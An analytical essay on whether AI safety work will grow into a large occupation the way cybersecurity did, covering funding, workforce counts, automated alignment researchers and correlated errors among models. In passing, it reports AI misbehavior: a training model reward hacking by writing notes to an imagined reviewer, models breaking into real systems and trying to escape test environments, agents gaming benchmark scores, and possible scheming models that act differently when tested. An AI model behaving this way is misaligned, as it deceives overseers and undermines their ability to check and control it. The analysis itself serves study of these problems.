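A fall in junior hiring could eventually cause a shortage of people able to check what machines produce. Bainbridge made an early version of this argument in the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which observes that automation takes away the practice that prepares people to supervise it. The first people to supervise an automated system had done its work by hand. In a passage that Happe and colleagues quote, Bainbridge describes them as "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

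Beginners in security have traditionally learned by running scans, reading logs and sorting alarms, which are among the easiest tasks to automate. An analyst who has never done this work may not notice when an AI system misreads a log.

Gan's model separates the number of experienced people from their skill. The formula for the number is roughly

Experienced people next year = those who stay + beginners who started L years ago and have now qualified

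Suppose a country has 1,000 experienced checkers and 5 percent leave each year, close to the rate implied by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for analysts. It needs 50 newly qualified people a year to replace them. If training takes eight years and the hiring of beginners falls by 40 percent, the number of experienced people stays at 1,000 for eight years. After that, only 30 people qualify each year, and the total falls gradually toward 600. It takes another 13 or 14 years to reach 800, half of the eventual decline. At the 3.3 percent departure rate in Gan's illustration, this takes about 21 years after the initial delay.

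The long delay makes the problem easy to miss, because employers who stop training beginners save money immediately and still have plenty of experts. The number of experts then declines slowly, which also gives employers time to respond. Higher pay for the remaining experts could attract newcomers, who would also need years of training.

Experienced workers could become less skilled as well as fewer. In Gan's model, people learn to evaluate work by practicing it themselves, so beginners who leave most tasks to a machine become weaker checkers. The claim about skill is the more distinctive one, because under almost any theory a fall in junior hiring will eventually reduce the number of experienced people, but their average skill will fall only if the lost practice mattered.

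Gan calls the prediction of a delayed shortage untested, and data ending in 2025 could not have tested it. Evidence from other fields is mixed, so how people use AI may affect their skills more than whether they use it. Happe and colleagues cite studies in which doctors who relied on AI diagnosis became worse at working without it. Cisco's report cites an experiment by Lira and colleagues (2025) in which people who practiced writing with AI put in less effort but did better in later tests without it.

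The prediction also depends on people still doing the checking in twenty years. If machines learn to evaluate flaws as quickly as they learned to write fuzzing harnesses, the need for human checkers could fall faster than the number of checkers. The worst case is that machines improve enough for employers to stop training people, but still need human supervision.

Cisco's report recommends having junior staff do basic tasks by hand for a time and then check AI-generated work. It compares this with airline pilots, who rehearse engine failures in simulators at intervals that regulators set. A security employer that followed this advice would pay for slower work now, and a rival could later hire away the experts it had trained. Smaller organizations in RAND's study already feared losing staff this way. Airlines face less of this problem because regulators make their competitors pay for the practice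 too.

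## Whether demand for AI safety work resembles demand for security

Employers train people only if they expect to need them later. Security employers had reason to expect this, because attackers kept adapting and thousands of organizations had something of their own to protect. The argument from security to AI safety holds only if AI safety has equally strong and lasting sources of demand.

Few writers have compared the two fields in detail, and most of the comparisons concern how to build and test systems, which doesn't settle how many people the work will employ. *Security Mindset*, by someone who had worked in computer security since 2000, argues that an AI system won't end up with the right goals by accident, just as software has no security features unless somebody designs them. A commenter on the post *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* calls computer security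 one of the best case studies for AI safety, but had seen little writing that connects the two. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveys staged attacks on AI systems and finds it still unclear how the practice relates to the security exercises it is named after.

### Opponents and unintended failures

AI safety and security face some of the same adversaries. People try to get AI models to help them commit crimes, and they change their approach when a developer blocks it. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* argues, as security economics does, that since no defense is perfect, the aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

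Developers can make misuse unprofitable, at least for a while. If a misuse is worth $1,000 to the attacker and costs $50 to carry out, the developer has to raise the cost twentyfold. After that, more work brings little benefit until the misuse becomes cheaper or more valuable. The Microsoft paper says the work as a whole will never be complete, but it also predicts that developers will largely bring one common attack on today's models under control, as they did with the buffer overflows of the early 2000s. Particular jobs can therefore disappear even if the field continues indefinitely.

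Other failures occur without an attacker. Microsoft's team found that larger models in one series followed instructions better, which made them more useful but could also make them easier to misuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model also added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Nobody had attacked the system or intended this behavior. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

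Failures like these look more like the problems software testers handle than those security analysts handle, and the number of testers fell in 2025. Once a team has a test for a known failure, a machine can rerun it on every new model, so demand for people depends on how often new *kinds* of failure appear. If each new model has ten new kinds and each kind takes 60 hours to understand, each model requires 600 hours of work. Releasing three times as many models triples the work only if each model still has ten new kinds of failure.

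An AI model might also become an opponent. *AI safety mindset* compares the intelligent adversaries of computer security with AI systems that may find clever, unforeseen ways to pursue their goals. There are already signs of this problem in training. When Anthropic built a monitor for its training tasks this summer, it had to modify the design so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade the monitor, a risk that testers of ordinary software don't face.

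Critics of the comparison reply that the training process isn't an adversary. It follows mathematical principles that don't change in response to researchers, who can study them and may learn to produce models that don't game their instructions. A hostile model would appear only after this had failed. If the critics are right, much of AI safety is a solvable research problem, and demand for that work would fall once it was solved. Demand will be more like demand for security if training keeps producing models that work around their checks. Which of these happens is a technical question that can't be settled using employment figures from another field.

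### Automation and human work at Microsoft

Microsoft's red team, which stages attacks on the company's AI products, dates from 2018. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The growing number of products and the widening range of possible harms made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a tool that generates test inputs, runs them and scores the responses. Here the increase in work led to the automation, which is the reverse of the view that tools create work.

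The paper reports that the tool helped the team find serious vulnerabilities faster and cover more kinds of harm. Without figures for staff or hours, it is unclear whether the faster searching saved more work than the wider coverage added.

The team also insists that people remain necessary. Models could score simple matters, such as whether a response contained hate speech, but were less reliable in specialized fields like medicine, so the team relied on experts. It wanted people who knew other cultures to define what counts as harm in those cultures, and people to judge how someone in distress might interpret a chatbot's reply. These harms take longer to assess than most security flaws because a model may produce a bad response only occasionally, for reasons nobody can identify, and reviewers may disagree about whether it is harmful.

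This is good evidence about the work in early 2025, when the paper appeared. It is weaker evidence about which judgments people will continue to make, because models have improved a great deal since then. The team also found that a model given safety training only in English behaved surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, which suggests there is less work than expected.

Counting the red team's members would understate the labor involved, because the team only identifies risks. Microsoft's product teams develop the remedies, so safety testing also supports some ordinary software developers' jobs.

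### Who pays

Organizations pay for security separately and for their own reasons, so no single customer can end the demand for security workers. A clinic pays to protect its patients' records, and a shop that takes cards has to meet the card industry's rules. Companies also have their own reasons to pay for some AI safety work. Microsoft, for example, tests products that it sells, and it could lose customers if one were harmful.

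Work on the most serious risks is harder to fund this way, because most of the loss would fall on other people. Suppose an AI company has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $50 billion. A precaution that halves the chance is worth $2.5 million a year to the company and $252.5 million a year to society as a whole, including the company. Unless the law or its customers make the company bear more of the loss, it has a commercial reason to pay only about 1 percent of what the precaution is worth to society.

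Philanthropy covers part of the difference. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists the main donors, though many of its figures are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
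| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, gave 72 percent of the listed total in 2025. A standard measure of concentration divides 1 by the sum of the funders' squared shares to give the equivalent number of equal-sized funders. That number is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.

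Even 3.0 is probably too high, since some donors appear in more than one row. Moskovitz, for example, is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, nearly half the total. But the table also leaves out most government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has a pooled research fund of over £27 million, to which several AI companies have contributed. Including these payers would make funding look less concentrated, but still far more concentrated than security funding.

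Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. (The table's 2025 figure is larger because it comes from grant lists with a different scope.) Coefficient Giving considers the work urgent mainly because transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts had thought, and because a wave of new donors may follow and organizations should be ready to use their money.

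Neither reason resembles a company's reason for buying security. The field's budget nearly tripled in a year after a few people changed their expectations, and it could shrink as fast if they changed their minds again. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an earlier edition of the funder list posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in many new ones.

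The new money may also depend on the industry it is meant to make safer. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* anticipates a further influx of donations after Anthropic goes public. A fall in the value of AI companies could cut safety budgets even if the dangers were unchanged. Security budgets also shrink in bad years, but a hospital still needs protection when security companies' share prices fall.

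### The engineers Anthropic moved to security

In early April 2026, Anthropic began an effort that temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Fortune (2026) also reports the April start, which was well before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during evaluations. The company described the effort on August 31, a month after those disclosures, which makes it look like a case of demand following incidents. Anthropic says it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

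Anthropic was therefore responding to a danger it expected. One count put the technical AI safety field at about 600 people in 2025, and Anthropic reassigned a quarter of that number without having to recruit anyone. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. A sudden need for labor can evidently be large and still create few lasting jobs.

The work was also mostly conventional security, such as restricting who could access the models and blocking outgoing network traffic by default. Product engineers could apparently do it at short notice. Moving 150 of them into research on why models cheat would be much harder.

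A less publicized problem at Anthropic is better evidence of a lasting need for people. The company trains models on many simulated tasks, called environments, and automated monitors flag those in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one the monitors flagged. The company froze changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use.

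This resembles the security operations centers described earlier, including the mistakes reviewers made. Some had dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The amount of checking grew with the amount of training, even without attacks from outsiders. But Anthropic's remedies included stricter specifications for new environments, which should reduce the number of flags a person has to read.

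The response to the July disclosures was largely more automation. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Some high-risk training also stayed on hold until people could review it. The incidents created tasks for people, but the company's account is mainly about tools and procedures rather than hiring.

### How many people work on AI safety

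*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the latest available count, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on related policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The United States alone had 192,900 security analysts in 2025, about 320 times the worldwide number of technical AI safety workers. It added roughly 10,000 analysts in a single year, more than 16 times the size of the technical AI safety field.

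The author listed organizations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, but describes the final number for each as an intuitive guess. The estimates include only people who work full-time on safety, so they leave out engineers who sometimes work on it.

Several readers thought the total was too low. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety workers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, but one commenter believed that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. Another noticed that revisions had consistently raised the counts for earlier years, and calculated that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current count. That would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people, still far fewer than work in security.

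The growth rate is uncertain too. Doubling in three years means growth of 26 percent a year, while a curve fitted to the new data gives 21 percent. The curve uses each organization's present staff count for all its earlier years, which overstates the field's earlier size and understates its growth. But the new list includes organizations missing from the old one, so the doubling may overstate growth.

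Funding is growing much faster than either rate. If Coefficient Giving's commitments rise 2.85-fold in 2026 while the field's workforce grows by 21 percent, its funding per worker will rise about 2.4-fold. Some of this money will pay for computing power. Resolution, a new alignment research organization, received $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on its hiring success and computing needs. Some will go to salaries, since Resolution pays well above nonprofit and university norms and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher pay.

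Coefficient Giving says AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them. ISC2 made similar claims about security, but it counted workers whom organizations had no budget to hire. Coefficient Giving is a funder with a billion dollars, and AI safety employers are raising pay, as one would expect if the shortage were real. But competition from AI companies for the same people would also push up pay, so these raises don't prove that the field needs a much larger workforce.

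### Researchers and operators

Most security analysts run and maintain defenses, while the organizations in the AI safety count mainly do research. A fairer comparison for AI safety research is the small group of people who look for unknown vulnerabilities. US statistics have no separate category for them. Zero Day Initiative, a program that rewards researchers for reporting flaws, claims more than 19,000 independent researchers worldwide, but this is its own figure and not a count of jobs.

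RAND's 2014 study placed people who could find hidden vulnerabilities in the top 1 to 5 percent of the cybersecurity workforce. Of today's 192,900 US analysts, that would be about 1,900 to 9,600 people. The range is rough because it combines an old estimate with a new count, but it is much closer to the size of the AI safety field than the full analyst count is.

This comparison gives less support to the argument from security. The growth in analysts' jobs could have come entirely from operations, while the number of vulnerability researchers hardly changed. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* also forecasts that AI agents will take over most of the work of vulnerability researchers specifically, rather than of analysts in general. But CyberSN recorded a rise in advertisements for security researchers in 2026, so the evidence for this smaller group is both limited and mixed.

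Even vulnerability researchers are an imperfect match for AI safety researchers. Many AI safety researchers invent methods of testing and training, so they resemble the inventors of fuzzing more than the people who use fuzzers. Three people wrote the original fuzzing study, and one service later applied the technique to 1,000 projects. Companies can often copy a safety method that works on another company's models, so the number of inventors needn't rise with the number of AI systems.

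Demand for operations staff could grow with the number of AI systems. Fortune reports that OpenAI has introduced tools that alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior by a model, and pause the activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. A company with such tools has to either keep someone available at night or accept the pauses. A security operations center needs 4.4 employees to keep one person on duty around the clock. At that ratio, ten AI companies with two people on duty each would need 88 employees in total. If 5,000 companies that use AI agents each kept one person on duty, they would need 22,000.

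If AI safety becomes a large occupation, the jobs would probably come from this second group of employers. But these employers may give the work to the security analysts who already watch their networks. The jobs would then count as security jobs in employment figures, and people training as AI safety researchers might not get them.

### The speed of change

Security workers had time to adjust to new tools. Miller and colleagues published their fuzzing study in 1990, Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, and language models began writing harnesses for it around 2023. Someone who learned to find flaws by hand in the 1990s could use that skill for much of their career.

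AI safety workers may have far less time. A common way to describe AI progress is by the length of the tasks that systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. If this length doubles at a steady rate, then

Growth during training = 2^(training time ÷ doubling time)

If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every year, it quadruples during a two-year training program and grows 32-fold during a five-year doctorate. Systems that could do a day's work when the doctoral student began would be able to do more than six weeks' work by the end. With a doubling every four months, the same growth would take 20 months. These rates are illustrations, and steady doubling for five years is a strong assumption. Being able to complete long tasks also doesn't necessarily mean that a system can choose the right ones.

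The important comparison is between training time and T, defined in the discussion of general AI as the number of years before machines master a new task. If T is two years and training takes five, machines will have taken over a particular task before people finish training for it. General skills, such as designing an experiment or noticing that a result is too good to be true, may stay useful longer.

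Recruiting experienced people avoids part of the delay. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot had made 95 of these grants by November 1, 2026, averaging about $59,000, according to Manifund. Anthropic's reassignment in April was even faster, but it mostly involved work that engineers already knew how to do.

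Funding can arrive faster than new staff. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution received confirmation of its grant in six weeks. An organization funded this quickly may find it easier to buy computing than to hire. Resolution plans to use some of its computing for "semiautomated" research, in which AI systems do part of the reasoning. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also predicts that AI will play a growing role in safety research, though it doubts that an AI scientist will solve the problem for us.

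Rapid progress can still raise employment at first. Coefficient Giving is spending more now because it thinks time may be short, and its grantees are hiring. An experienced engineer who can start next month may benefit from that demand, but a student who begins a doctorate this year is relying on it to last until the early 2030s.

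## Whether AI safety work can be checked as software flaws can

How much AI safety work machines take over depends partly on how easily people can check the quality of that work. Security tools took over much of the search for software flaws partly because their results are easy to check.

### Why a crash is easy to check

A fuzzer saves the file that triggers each crash, so anyone who doubts a report can repeat the crash. This check works however the tool found the file, so a developer can safely use reports from a tool that nobody understands.

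Checking a patch is nearly as easy, because a developer can rerun the patched program on the same file. If the program still crashes, the patch has failed. A clean run doesn't prove that the patch worked, since it might block that one file without removing the flaw. Still, a machine can use this test to reject many bad patches before a person reviews any.

Neither check needs a test oracle, because a crash is a fault in any program. A model that flatters its users doesn't crash.

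### Three kinds of safety claim

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp research tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

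Claims about an AI model can be ranked in a similar way, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Kind of claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured behavior on a fixed test | The model obeyed 3 of 1,000 malicious instructions hidden in web pages | Run the test again |
| Behavior in untested conditions | Customers will see this less than once in a million pages | Test a large sample of realistic pages |
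| The reason for a behavior | The model ignores the instructions because it shares its developer's aims, and not because it recognizes a test | Weigh indirect evidence from many experiments |

The number of trials needed to support a claim about untested conditions grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. Three thousand trials without a failure are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but equally good evidence for a rate below 1 in a million takes 3 million trials. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software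 needs.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, more trials of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

Claims about why a model behaves as it does are even harder to check, because two explanations can predict the same behavior in every test anyone has run. Researchers can't find out which is right by giving a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues say researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the model they care about, which is itself a fuzzy task.

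### Anthropic's automated researchers

The deception experiment mentioned in the opening section comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to correct ten failures in measured behavior. The others included sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support).

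For each failure, agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 trained a small open model to behave better. They worked as follows.

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others worked in parallel. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
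4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. Then the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

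A model that goes from 60 percent to 80 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the share closed on three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven results. Closing 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks gives 0.4, whereas the ordinary average is 0.57. A method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

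The agents reduced all ten failures. In every case the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also helped in nearly all comparisons using Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation. A variety of tests was necessary, because training against a single benchmark didn't produce a fix that carried over to others.

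Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent.

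The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw the score each time. Scoring by geometric mean especially disadvantaged untested ideas, because an idea that improved four benchmarks but not the fifth scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

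Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the chosen method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points too high. The unseen benchmark and the Petri audits are good evidence that the improvements were real, but the comparison with people used the scores that the agents had been maximizing.

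In a second, fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, a less encouraging result for people who expect to keep their jobs by choosing research directions. In both groups, though, people had made the larger choices of which failures to study and which benchmarks to use.

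The study also includes an early test on a more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released version scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, and the result covers only those ten failures.

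Chen and colleagues say their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, and a method could have harmed abilities they didn't measure. In an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they claimed that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The later wording is better because fallible humans choose the benchmarks.

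### Research without a score to maximize

Opus 4.8 did much worse when no benchmark defined success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect that the data reaching a model has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

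The agents did all the engineering with almost no technical help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both graders found the initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas, but they gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for weaker claims. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its method after five. The other tried a few possible warning signals without success and argued that no such signal existed, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unused.

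AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. These rejections are only weak evidence that AI systems can already judge research better than they can do it. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside review tool had also recommended accepting early drafts.

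Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth reporting. The project's leaders disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They reran one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. Their collaborators were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering, as nine of the eleven who gave a prediction expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

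Both studies relied mainly on Opus 4.8, so the difference between their results probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. An agent that can see its score after every attempt doesn't need good judgment about which attempts are promising. The agents in the second study needed that judgment but had nothing reliable to learn it from during the run.

### Programs that fail together

An obvious remedy is to have one machine check another. Engineers in the 1970s had a similar idea, called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed using two versions as a test oracle, assuming an output is correct whenever both versions produce it.

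The method works best if the versions fail independently. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 tests would then fail together once in a million tests.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on the same million random inputs. The programs were very reliable: six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs.

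If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed.

Some students made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to test whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one case. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed occurred at both universities.

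One of their possible explanations is that compilers and ordinary tests catch the mistakes that only one programmer makes but miss those that many people tend to make. This matters for AI safety because, if it is true, the faults left after an easy round of checking are the ones that another checker is most likely to miss too.

The experiment used short programs and a single problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

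*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these failed on the same input in 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected by chance. Using different programming languages made little difference, since Shape of Code counts between 424 and 426 shared failures within each of the three languages.

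Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three voting programs. In 68 percent of the possible groups of three, the majority was never wrong. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had thought ambiguity wasn't the cause in their experiment.

### Errors that AI models share

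AI models also make many of the same mistakes in larger comparisons. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. With programs from a single model, the share was below 30 percent.

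A majority vote among models can be less accurate than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

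The same problem limits the value of averaging forecasts. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, then

Typical error of the average = typical error of one × √((1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecast errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among those of human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8 percent when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 32 percent when it is 0.2, which is within the human range. The models date from the time of GPT-4o, so newer ones may differ.

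Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate models, even when different companies built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice.

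Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake.

This is a reason for caution about the rate of cheating in the Anthropic study. Chen and colleagues report cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the best methods the study reports came from cheating. But the agents ran on Opus 4.8, the same model that confirmed the cases. If the model consistently misses some kind of cheating, the count will be too low.

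Human checkers could remain valuable even if they are no more accurate than machines, provided they make different mistakes. Suppose a research project contains 100 serious errors and an AI checker misses 10 of them. A second checker that also misses 10 percent of errors, but independently of the first, would leave one. If the second checker were instead another copy of the AI and missed 60 percent of the errors that got past the first, six would remain.

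The advantage has limits. Bowkis and colleagues point out that human reviewers share biases too, and that training AI systems to win human approval concentrates their remaining errors where people are least likely to notice them.

Shared errors also affect how researchers combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten AI-written papers, each suggesting that a new model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). To put numbers on this, suppose that before the papers there was a 20 percent chance that the model was scheming, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would make a scheming model's results look the same as a harmless one's. The chance of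 scheming is then about 1 in 41, even if every paper reports its results correctly.

### What a missed failure costs

A checker's mistakes matter less if somebody can correct them later. When a security flaw gets past every check, the software's maker can usually release a patch, as Mozilla did for the hundreds of flaws that Mythos found in Firefox. A patch may not undo all the damage, since a clinic can't make stolen records private again, but the company can still learn from the mistake.

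Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks a safe way to learn like this. Researchers who wrongly conclude that a very capable model is safe may discover their mistake only after the model causes a catastrophe. The error could also spread, because each generation of AI systems helps assess the next in the plan they examine. If each assessment had a 2 percent chance of missing a serious problem, the chance of at least one miss in ten generations would be about 18 percent.

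The cost of a miss determines how much checking is worth paying for. Suppose an extra review costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a miss from 2 percent to 1 percent. If a miss would cost $1 million before the patch arrived, the review saves an average of $10,000 and isn't worth buying. If a miss would cost $10 billion, the review saves an average of $100 million. The same tool can therefore be good enough to replace people in security but not in AI safety.

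One could reply that AI failures so far have mostly been correctable too. Anthropic, for example, caught and corrected the model that wrote notes to "the reviewer". Bowkis and colleagues concede that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. If later models fail as visibly, developers can keep finding and fixing problems much as software companies do.

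This reply is persuasive for failures that are frequent, visible and limited in effect, which probably include most failures users meet today. It is weaker as a forecast, because a record of discovered failures can't include the ones nobody noticed. It also depends on models continuing to reveal what they are doing. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, so testing each fix would be slow, and safety might improve more slowly than capability.

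### What this means for human labor

The safety work most like fuzzing is the search for behavior that leaves a clear record. Testers can check a log to see whether a model followed a hidden instruction or tried to leave its test environment, and anyone can repeat the test. Machines can do most of this searching, as they do in fuzzing. People still have to build the test environments and decide what counts as a failure, but a few people can support a very large number of searches.

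Work on benchmarked failures such as sycophancy is closer to regression testing. The benchmark is the oracle, and people supplied it in advance. The trial and error is already cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. The same amount would pay for about 6.4 hours of human work at the $150 an hour they paid their researchers.

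In benchmarked work, people therefore shift to writing and validating benchmarks and replacing those that have become too easy. These tasks may be automated too. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would automatically turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, much as language models learned to write fuzzing harnesses.

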